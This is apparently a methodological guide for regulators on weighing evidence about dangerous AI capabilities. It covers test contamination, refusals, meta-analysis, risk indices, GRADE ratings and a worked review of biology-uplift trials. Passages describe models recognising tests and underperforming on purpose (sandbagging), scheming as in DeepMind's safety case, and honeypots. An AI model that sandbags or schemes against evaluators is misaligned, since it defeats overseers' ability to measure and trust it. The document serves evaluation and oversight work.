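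Reviewers should trust a score more if the testers kept some questions private, generated new ones automatically, or wrote the questions after the model's training ended. A public benchmark may also include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in training data and remove it.

If a model has memorised a test's answers, its score exaggerates the danger when the harm depends on solving new problems. But the result can still be worrying when an attacker only needs a known procedure, because a model that has memorised the procedure can supply it.

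### Did refusals hide ability?

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may score badly on questions it could answer. Suppose it refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. A report that counts refusals as wrong answers will give it 45%. Had it answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the 40 it got right.

Reviewers should check whether a study reports how many times the model refused and whether it includes a second test with safeguards removed. The EU's code provides for giving outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Refusals don't bias the results, though, when the review question is about a product's ordinary users.

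### Could the model tell it was being tested?

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which testers call sandbagging. This would understate its capability, and in a test of behaviour it could also make the model look safer than it is. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats detecting an evaluation and underperforming as deception.

Testers can train the model on correct solutions, which may force it to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only where people already have solutions to train on, so it could not reveal a way of hacking that no human has discovered. Testers can also set a honeypot, a situation where the model seems able to do harm unobserved. They learn something important if the model misbehaves, but good behaviour may only mean that it recognised the trap.

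Reviewers can check whether the task looked artificial and whether anyone searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. They will often have to answer "no information". Higgins and colleagues treat missing information as a concern when a report would be expected to include it, and a report would now be expected to cover whether the model suspected a test.

### Was the human comparison fair?

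A score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three developers' reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on its chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

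One comparison between a model and experts on a virology test was not quite fair, because the experts had to identify every correct option while the model had to choose only one. This made the model look better relative to the experts than it should have. Comparing a model with hurried or poorly qualified people has the same effect. Letting the people search the web, but not the model, has the opposite effect.

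### Who paid for the test and ran it?

Medical evidence suggests that sponsorship matters even when a study looks sound. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined papers comparing drug and device studies by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report that the product worked. The usual quality checks did not explain the gap, and the sponsored studies had better blinding. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

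No comparable figure exists for AI, and the direction of bias is harder to predict. A developer has a reason to find that its model is safe enough to release, so its most likely error is to understate dangerous capability. But a company that sells protection against AI attacks may benefit from an alarming result.

Besides recording who chose and paid the testers, reviewers can check whether the testers published their own findings. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes its own assessment alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate. This gives readers some protection against selective quotation. SecureBio also corrects its reports when it finds errors.

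### Is enough reported to check it?

These questions aren't much use if the report doesn't contain the answers. McCaslin and colleagues used feedback from 23 experts to design STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, comparison with people or another baseline, and interpretation of the results. Under STREAM, a report should include, among other things, an example question, the exact model version, the safeguards in place and the number of runs. It should also explain what results would have led to a different conclusion, and whether the developer decided this in advance.

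Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. Developers can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if they show them to an independent body that publicly vouches for them. The score measures only how well a test is reported, so a clear account of a terrible test could get full marks. Reviewers should not treat the score as a rating of the evidence.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusions. For each model, the best-reported test at least partly met the following number of applicable criteria.

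| Model report | Criteria met at least partly, best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Missing details can change what a result appears to mean. When the virology test's designers used its harder format, o3 scored 44% and its predecessor o1 scored 35%. OpenAI used the easier format, with one correct choice, and reported that both models scored 59%, which on its own suggests no progress.

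This is a small sample, and reporting may have improved since. All three assessors also helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. A broader survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), scored the documentation of 50 models. A few leading developers reached 80%, but most scored below 60%, and missing information about deceptive behaviour was among the largest sources of lost points. The survey found 97 different headings for information about usage alone, so a reviewer who searches system cards by keyword will miss relevant information.

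### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Reviewers would have an easier job if developers stated the assumptions behind their tests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation require this. For an existing model, they identify three main assumptions: that the testers considered every relevant threat, that the substitute tasks were valid, and that elicitation was adequate. They list seven more for predictions about future models, including that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous capability does. Under their proposal, developers would publish and justify their assumptions, outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate.

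The last step is the most controversial. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, particularly for models acting autonomously, so a strict version of the rule could halt much frontier development. A regulator could require disclosure without the automatic halt, but would then have to decide what to do about a weak justification.

Some of the proposal has since appeared in practice, mostly through safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a method in which developers write each step of the argument as an explicit claim. For example, if the argument assumes that a test represents real conditions, developers state that as a separate claim, which reviewers can challenge.

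Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind assumed that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Six outside reviewers tested this assumption in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither incident involved stealth, so a model with access to important systems might not need stealth to cause severe harm either. The review took about four person-months and was possible only because DeepMind had published its reasoning.

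Companies have been slower to state assumptions in their general safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 10% on outlining the assumptions behind its assurance processes, and suggested that the developer address sandbagging. The EU's code requires developers to update their reports if new developments materially undermine the external validity of their tests. Updating a report is a weaker remedy than stopping development, but the requirement means that a justification can stop being valid.

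### An invented evaluation, line by line

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 40 hacking exercises and reports that it solved 12, or 30%. In each exercise, the model must retrieve a secret piece of text from a computer with a known flaw. The developer concludes that the model could not help a small criminal group take over a company's server. The table contains an appraisal of that conclusion.

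| Question | What the report shows | Concern | Likely effect on measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task stand for the harm? | Each exercise has one planted flaw and no defenders | Some | Unclear: real networks are harder to attack, but may offer other routes |
| Was elicitation adequate? | One attempt per exercise, with basic tools | High | Understated |
| Had the model seen the test? | 24 exercises were public before training ended; the model solved 10 of these and 2 of the 16 private ones | High | Overstated |
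| Did refusals hide ability? | Safeguards stayed on, and the model refused 6 private exercises | High | Understated |
| Could the model tell? | The instructions mention a hacking competition; nobody checked the model's reasoning | Some | Understated, if it has any effect |
| Was the human comparison fair? | Professionals solved 24 exercises, with web access that the model lacked | Some | Understated relative to people |
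| Who paid and ran it? | The developer did both | Some | Probably understated |
| Is enough reported? | No example exercise, and no score stated in advance that would have changed the conclusion | Some | Unclear |

The errors run in both directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, so 30% is not a useful estimate. The private exercises are more informative. The model solved two of the 16, but without refusals it might have solved as many as eight, and more attempts or better tools could have raised the number further. The developer's conclusion that the model lacks the capability is therefore at high risk of bias.

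The same test supports a different claim much better, that the model can solve some hacking exercises it has never seen. It solved two private exercises with weak tools and its safeguards on. If those exercises really were private and the scoring was correct, the faults that understate capability cannot account for the successes. A reviewer should rate the two claims separately and ask the developer to rerun the private exercises with safeguards off, better tools and many more attempts.

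## Combining unlike results and rating certainty

Once reviewers have appraised each study, the results still differ in their units and faults, but the regulator wants one answer. Reviewers can count the studies, pool their results, arrange them in a structured account, build an index or feed them into a risk model. Each method discards some information, and reviewers should name their choice in the protocol.

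### Counting studies

Suppose ten small experiments test whether a chatbot helps novices, and three find a statistically significant benefit. If chatbots made no difference and each experiment had a 5% chance of a false positive, three or more positive results would occur only about 1% of the time. If chatbots did help and each experiment had a 30% chance of detecting it, three positive results would be the expected number. The results therefore favour an effect, although a reader who counted each experiment as a vote for or against one would conclude that the evidence is mostly against it.

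Reviewers can do better by counting the direction of each result. They record an experiment as positive if the AI group outperformed the comparison group by any amount, so a small study no longer counts as evidence of no effect just because it is small. If AI made no difference, about half the experiments should come out positive. This count still treats a gain of one percentage point the same as a gain of fifty, and it will be wrong if researchers withheld their unfavourable results.

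### Meta-analysis

For a meta-analysis, reviewers need an effect estimate from each study, all on the same scale, and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study. The basic method gives more weight to more precise studies. If study i has estimate yᵢ and standard error sᵢ, then:

- weight: wᵢ = 1 / sᵢ²
- pooled estimate: m = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ
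- standard error of the pooled estimate: 1 / √Σwᵢ

When studies are pooled by inverse variance, a study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. Suppose two experiments each find that AI raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 6. Neither result is significant on its own (p is about 0.10). Pooling them leaves the estimate at 10 points but reduces the standard error to 4.2 and p to about 0.02.

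This version assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, which is hard to believe when the models and tasks differ. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary from study to study. Reviewers first measure the disagreement among k studies with a quantity called Q, then use it to estimate the variance of the true effects, τ²:

- Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − m)²
- τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ), or zero if this is negative
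- new weight: 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)
- I² = 100% × (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative

The formula for τ² is the DerSimonian-Laird estimator, one of several in use. I² is the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce.

If a third experiment, on a newer model, finds a gain of 34 points with the same standard error of 6, the pooled estimate becomes 18 points. Under the single-effect assumption, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 25. But Q is 10.7, I² is 81% and τ is about 12.5 points, so the random-effects interval is much wider, from about 2 to 34. Even this interval is optimistic, because three studies are too few to estimate τ well.

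The average of 18 points also doesn't match the result of any of the three experiments. If the newer model explains the gap, reviewers should report about 10 points for the older models and 34 for the newer one. Reviewers can't use I² to decide whether the gap matters, because very large experiments could give a high I² even if their results differed by only a point or two.

Pooling reduces random error but not bias that the studies share. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR in which elicitation changed results on some tasks much more than the model version did. If every tester used the same weak tools, the studies might agree closely, and the meta-analysis would produce a narrow interval around a figure that is too low. Reviewers can also overstate their precision by counting ten tests that one developer ran on one model as ten independent studies.

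A rule about when to pool results prevents some of this. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of medical AI, pooled accuracy only where at least five studies had measured it on the same category of image with comparable training data. Few questions about dangerous capabilities would meet those conditions today.

### Structured synthesis without pooling

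When studies are too different to pool, reviewers can still follow fixed rules for grouping them and describing the pattern. Medical reviewers have a guideline for this called SWiM (synthesis without meta-analysis). *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 2,289 reports on AI routing, meaning methods for choosing which part of a model, which model or which agent handles an input. The reports used 228 named benchmarks and 81 metrics, so they had no common effect to average.

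Mai and colleagues sorted the reports into 20 families of methods. For each family they calculated the share of reports that claimed an improvement over their own baseline, with a confidence interval, and the share that reported the outcome at all. Among reports on methods that blend several components' outputs, 43% of those that gave a result for computing cost claimed a reduction. But 47% gave no result for it, so only 22% of all the reports on these methods claimed a reduction. Mai and colleagues warn that the absolute percentages overstate the benefit, because researchers choose their own baselines, and that only the comparison between families is informative.

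They also repeated the analysis on subsets of the reports. Across the 20 families, the more often a family's reports claimed better quality, the less often they claimed lower computing cost (a correlation of −0.54). Among the 1,058 reports with a named journal or conference, the correlation shrank to −0.13, which could easily be chance. A reviewer who ran only the first analysis would have reported a trade-off that may not exist.

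A regulator usually needs to know the size of an effect, not just its direction. Reviewers can instead report a profile, which gives each kind of result in its own units. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FUSE* that a profile is the only legitimate way to report their three measurements of each model: its hazardous knowledge, its resistance to repeated attempts to get past its safeguards, and how usable its harmful answers are. The first is a statistical estimate of ability and the other two are rubric scores, so they think adding them would be meaningless. They also report how often a model complies alongside how harmful its answers are, because giving a very harmful answer to one request in a hundred is a different problem from giving the same answer to half of them.

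The objection to adding raw units is sound, but a regulator deciding whether to approve or restrict a model will still weigh knowledge against safeguards. A profile lets the regulator make that trade-off openly, whereas an index uses the trade-off already chosen by whoever built it.

### A composite index

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that leaves some of those choices to the user. The Systemic Risk Index covers 18 models and sorts 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks into the four risks that the EU's code of practice prioritises: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer model.

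The index bases its final score on a model's answers to altered versions of the original questions, because the originals may have been in the model's training data. Some versions reword the request, change its tone or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Others place the request in an invented workplace, with documents and a conversation history. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did.

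Users can then combine the safety score s with a measure of general capability c, also out of 100, through a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The user chooses the weight w. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 only lack of capability does. Suppose one model scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, while another scores 60 for safety and 20 for capability. At w = 0, the first leads by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5, the first scores √(80 × 40), or about 57, and the second scores √(60 × 80), or about 69, so the ranking reverses even though the evidence is the same. A geometric mean also stops a good score on one part from fully making up for a terrible score on the other, because a zero on either part makes the whole score zero.

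The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much as the formula. The CBRN score comes from two sets of harmful requests, so it mostly measures whether a model refuses them. The dashboard displays a test of hazardous knowledge but leaves it out of the grade. A model could earn a high CBRN score while containing extensive hazardous knowledge that someone could extract after removing its safeguards. The capability setting doesn't solve this, because it uses a general intelligence index rather than a measure of dangerous skills. The loss-of-control score comes from a single benchmark of forced-choice questions.

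Emmerson and colleagues state that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk, but users may miss this. In their survey of 21 people, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The survey did not test their understanding.

### The average or the worst case

The dashboard also lets users switch between average and worst-case scoring. Average scoring counts every altered version of an item, while worst-case scoring counts only the version on which the model did worst. The index then averages those lowest scores across items. Switching from average to worst-case scoring lowers the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

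Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3.7 Flash have almost identical average scores, 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 49.3. The Llama model's safe behaviour depends much more on how someone phrases the request, which can't be seen from the averages.

The average suits harms that accumulate over ordinary use. If a model gives bad medical advice, the total harm depends on how many people ask and how often the answer is wrong, so a regulator should want the average over questions that patients ask rather than over unusual test questions.

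A regulator should use the worst case when an attacker chooses the wording and can keep trying, since the attacker needs only one version to work. The worst case is also the better guide when one success could do irreversible harm, or when the question is whether a model has a capability at all. But the average success rate matters more if a failed attempt would expose the attacker, who then can't simply try again.

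Worst-case scores fall as testers add more conditions, even if the model has no particular weakness. Suppose a model fails at random one time in ten under each of five conditions. Its average score will be 90, but it will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), so its worst-case score will be about 59. Two worst-case scores are comparable only if the testers made the same number of attempts, and that number should reflect how many a real attacker could make. The lowest score for an item may also result from a grading mistake, so a regulator should have the most alarming results reproduced before relying on them.

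The index's worst case is also less extreme than the term suggests, because it averages the lowest scores over hundreds of items. One disastrous answer barely changes it, so a regulator worried about a single catastrophic capability needs to look at the individual items.

### Risk models and expert estimates

An index ranks models but gives no estimate of how much harm to expect. For that, analysts build risk models, which trace the path from a capability to its consequences. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, expected annual damage is the product of four factors:

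damage = attackers × attempts per attacker each year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $2 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, and the success rate to 3%, the damage more than doubles to about $4.3 million, although no factor rises by more than half.

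No benchmark measures these factors directly, so analysts ask experts to estimate them from benchmark results. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, then estimate each factor for attackers who have that model. In a pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, an expert raised the estimated success probability of one attack step by 5% after learning that a model could solve one hacking exercise.

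Under the procedure, known as IDEA, experts make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then revise them alone. For each factor, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The analysts then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from these ranges and multiplies the values together. The result is a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

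This takes a lot of expert time. For the cyber study, the analysts invited 43 experts, and nine took part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, which could require 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight, the analysts used a language model to simulate five experts. On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Some simulated estimates also fell as the benchmark task became harder, which makes no sense when the model being assessed could do all the easier tasks too. The analysts advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

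Adding more experts would not fix a flaw in the structure of the calculation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that most current models assume their factors are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If one underlying skill decides all five, it succeeds 50% of the time. The cyber study reduces this problem by asking for the probability of each step given success at the previous one.

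Jackson and colleagues say that nobody has a principled way to combine test results, incident records and expert judgment. The three also overlap, because experts base their judgments on the tests and incidents.

Biological risk is harder to model than cyber risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can check their intuitions against decades of breach reports, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that never happened. Still, the lack of recent biological attacks puts a rough upper limit on how often they occur now.

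For now, a regulator can learn more from a risk model's structure than from its total. The structure shows which factor the experts disagree about most, and therefore which test would be most worth commissioning. The model's predictions can also be checked against events. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, analysts know that something in the model is wrong.

### How much a negative test proves

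Much of the evidence on whether a model has a capability at all consists of tests that it failed. Bayes' rule shows how far a failure should lower a reviewer's estimate. In an invented example, the reviewer thinks before the test that there is a 30% chance the model has the capability. The test detects the capability in 70% of models that have it and gives a false positive for 5% of models that do not.

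Among 1,000 models like this one, 300 would have the capability and 700 would not. The test would miss 90 of the 300 and correctly clear 665 of the 700. Of the 755 models that test negative, 90 would have the capability, so a negative result lowers the probability that this model has it from 30% to about 12%.

If a second, independent test is equally good, it misses 27 of those 90 models and clears about 632 of the 665. The probability falls to 27 in 659, or about 4%.

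But if the second test uses the same weak tools as the first, it will miss the same 90 models, and repeating it will leave the probability at about 12%. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If a shared weakness accounts for 60 of the 90 misses and chance for the other 30, two negative results lower the probability only to about 9%, and a third test of the same kind hardly changes it. A regulator with one negative test should therefore ask for a second test that could fail for different reasons, using other tools, other testers or a version of the model without safeguards.

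A positive result from the first test would have been more informative. Of the 245 models that would test positive, 210 have the capability, so the probability would rise to about 86%.

Reviewers may disagree about the starting probability. One who begins at 10% ends at about 3% after a single negative test, and one who begins at 60% ends at about 32%. To avoid imposing a starting point, reviewers can report the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the model has the capability divided by the chance of the result if it does not. Here the ratio is 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32, and readers can multiply their own starting odds by it.

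The detection rate is usually the weakest of the three numbers. Testers can estimate it by running the test on models known to have the capability, but they can't do this for a capability that no model has yet shown. Detection may also get worse as models improve. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) works through a theoretical case in which testers have few tests for the most dangerous abilities, and detection drops to 10% beyond a certain level. In one version, they have a 40% chance of never noticing that a model has crossed the danger threshold.

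Negative results are even weaker evidence when the behaviour is rare. If a model produces a dangerous output once in 100 attempts, there is only about a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean attempts. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 97%, so 300 clean attempts prove almost nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* contrasts this with a harmful output that testers have reproduced, which multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by one over the false-positive rate, or by 100 if that rate is 1%.

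### GRADE's levels and reasons

Whichever method reviewers use, they must say how far a regulator should trust the answer. In GRADE, they rate each finding separately, across all the studies that bear on it. The table shows the four levels of certainty. Its definitions follow *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review of treatments for jaw disorders, and its wording adapts the standard phrases in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*.

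| Certainty | Meaning | How to word a finding |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | AI raises novices' success |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but may be substantially different | AI probably raises novices' success |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | AI may raise novices' success |
| Very low | Reviewers have very little confidence in the estimate | The effect of AI on novices' success is very uncertain |

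When the certainty of uplift is rated low, the true effect could just as well be larger than the estimate as smaller, so a regulator would be wrong to read "low certainty of uplift" as "little uplift."

Each of the five reasons for downgrading can lower a finding's rating by one level, or two if the concern is very serious. Under *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a *BMJ* series on the system's essentials, reviewers can also raise the rating of well-conducted non-randomised studies that show a large effect. To judge risk of bias, reviewers compare the results of the better and worse studies. If the results agree, the worse studies' faults probably did not produce the finding.

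Reviewers must also decide exactly which claim they are rating, because the same studies can give good evidence that AI helps novices at all but poor evidence that it helps them by at least 10 percentage points. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers this choice together with imprecision.

### Adapting GRADE to AI

GRADE starts evidence from randomised trials at high certainty and evidence from other studies at low. These starting levels fit uplift studies, but most AI evidence comes from tests with no groups to randomise. Mai and colleagues faced a similar problem with their routing reports. In their methods section, they start descriptive findings at high and claims that one method outperforms another at low. But according to the heading of their results table, all ratings start at high and lose a level for each serious concern.

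The starting level affects the final certainty rating. The reviewers' best-supported comparative finding was that, within a single model, reports on methods that blend components claim better quality more often and lower computing requirements less often. They rated the certainty of this finding as low, mainly because 38% of the reports had a high risk of bias and because researchers had chosen their own baselines for comparison. These two concerns lowered the rating from high to low, but would have lowered it to very low if it had started at low. Reviewers of AI evidence should set the starting levels in the protocol and apply them consistently.

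For dangerous capabilities, the starting certainty level should depend on the claim. "This model can do the task" could start at high if testers reproduced the success and checked the scoring, because showing that something is possible doesn't require a control group. "AI makes people better at the task" should start at high only if it rests on randomised experiments. "This model cannot do the task" should start at low, because it depends on how likely the tests were to detect the ability if the model had it, which testers can rarely measure.

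The five reasons for downgrading also need some changes.

| Reason | Usual question | Change for AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did faults in the studies distort the result? | Consider the direction. Weak elicitation is no reason to doubt a capability that testers demonstrated anyway |
| Inconsistency | Do the results differ for no known reason? | Group results by model generation and elicitation first. Newer models doing better is a trend, not a contradiction |
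| Indirectness | Do the people, treatment and outcome match the question? | Check the model version, the safeguards and the distance between the test task and real harm |
| Imprecision | Are there too few data to settle the question? | Count different tasks and repeated runs separately. A thousand runs of one task are still one task |
| Publication bias | Could missing studies change the answer? | Ask whether the developer has listed every test it ran |

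Two of these, imprecision and publication bias, will often cause trouble. Mai and colleagues found that only 25% of the reports with experimental comparisons gave repeated runs or any other measure of variability for their main results. The usual check for publication bias is a funnel plot, which compares the results of small and large studies and needs an effect size from each. Mai and colleagues had no effect sizes, so they compared publication types. Reports with a named journal or conference claimed better quality 79% of the time, and preprints did so 74% of the time, a small gap that is consistent with a preference for favorable results. *Core GRADE 4* advises suspicion when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies, but reviewers of AI evidence should downgrade for publication bias only when withheld results could plausibly reverse the finding.

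GRADE is poorly suited to expert interviews and misuse reports, which seldom contain an effect to estimate. *GUEST* (Kitchenham et al., 2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews that use AI tools, lists criteria that suit such material better: the studies' limitations, how well the finding accounts for the data, how rich and plentiful the data are, and how relevant they are to the question.

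The three invented experiments on novices show how a rating works. They were randomised, so the finding starts at high certainty. Reviewers take off one level for inconsistency, because I² is 81% and three experiments are too few to tell whether the newer model is the reason. They take off another for indirectness, because the novices completed a laboratory exercise, not an attack. The claim that AI helps novices at all is therefore rated low. The claim that it helps them by at least 10 points drops another level, to very low, for imprecision, because the interval runs from about 2 to 34. Using GRADE's wording, reviewers would tell the regulator that AI may help novices with the exercise, but that it is very uncertain whether the gain reaches 10 points.

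## A worked review of AI help with biology tasks

This example reviews experiments on whether access to a language model helps people perform biology tasks relevant to misuse, compared with the internet alone. There are now enough of these experiments to compare. The review covers both novices and trained scientists, and the outcome is success at a task, either on a computer or in a laboratory. It excludes tests of a model working alone because they cannot show what a person could do with its help.

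Two studies from February 2026 supply most of the evidence. Both tested novices who used largely the same AI models, but one found little or no benefit and the other found a large benefit.

### Novices in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques involved. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used harmless materials to work on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without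 the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

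The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size assuming that about 19% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The results for individual tasks lean slightly towards AI. People with AI did better on four of the five, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% (p = 0.059). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, and the usual two-sided test would give a higher value. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Those steps are not independent evidence, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it. Among the 128 participants who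 attended nearly all the sessions, the advantage in cell culture was larger and statistically significant. Reviewers should still prefer the result for all 153 participants, because access to AI may have affected who stayed.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It predicts that AI would multiply novices' success rate by 1.42 on a new task of the same kind, with a 95% Bayesian credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. Combining the tasks makes good use of sparse data, but the 1.42 is a prediction about a task that nobody performed. For the three core tasks, the same model gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The observed ratio of 0.79 happens to have the same upper limit of 2.62, so it is easy to confuse with the predicted 1.42.

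The main result has a low risk of bias on the five points that Cochrane's tool covers. The people who measured the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues counted as failures the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The researchers lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group. One of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

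Indirectness is a bigger problem. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. A real attacker would have to do all of this, but might have more than eight weeks.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems to be solved on a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the longest.

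People with AI were right more than 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for people without it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. On a virology troubleshooting test, it averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the group without AI.

On the remaining set, a long virology problem, the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for this problem, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on the other sets came from finding and digesting information, and the size of the uplift depends on how well the comparison group can search. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions in the version they gave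 to people.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices could spend an hour and a half on the same virology question.

However, novices often did worse with AI than the AI did alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The gap has probably widened since. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models score 55% to 61% on the virology test without human help. Novices who learned when to rely on the models could therefore gain much more than those tested.

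The study has a higher risk of bias than the laboratory trial. Ten people produced the answers for six of the eight sets, so the results come from few novices, however many questions they answered. Participants switched between conditions in a fixed rather than random order. Everyone knew which condition they were in and could stop when they felt they were making no progress, so people without AI may have given up sooner. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. Several of the researchers had also helped build the virology test.

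Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, but this figure deserves caution. A language model coded it from participants' notes, so anyone who didn't mention a difficulty counted as having none. The percentages also fit a group of 77, more than the 57 people in the whole study, so the analysis probably counted some people once for each test they took.

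### Smaller and older trials

The earlier experiments are worth including, mainly as history. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, covers both the RAND experiment on attack planning and one that OpenAI ran with 100 people and GPT-4. Neither found a significant effect. RAND's participants used public versions of the models and ran into refusals, which would have reduced any benefit.

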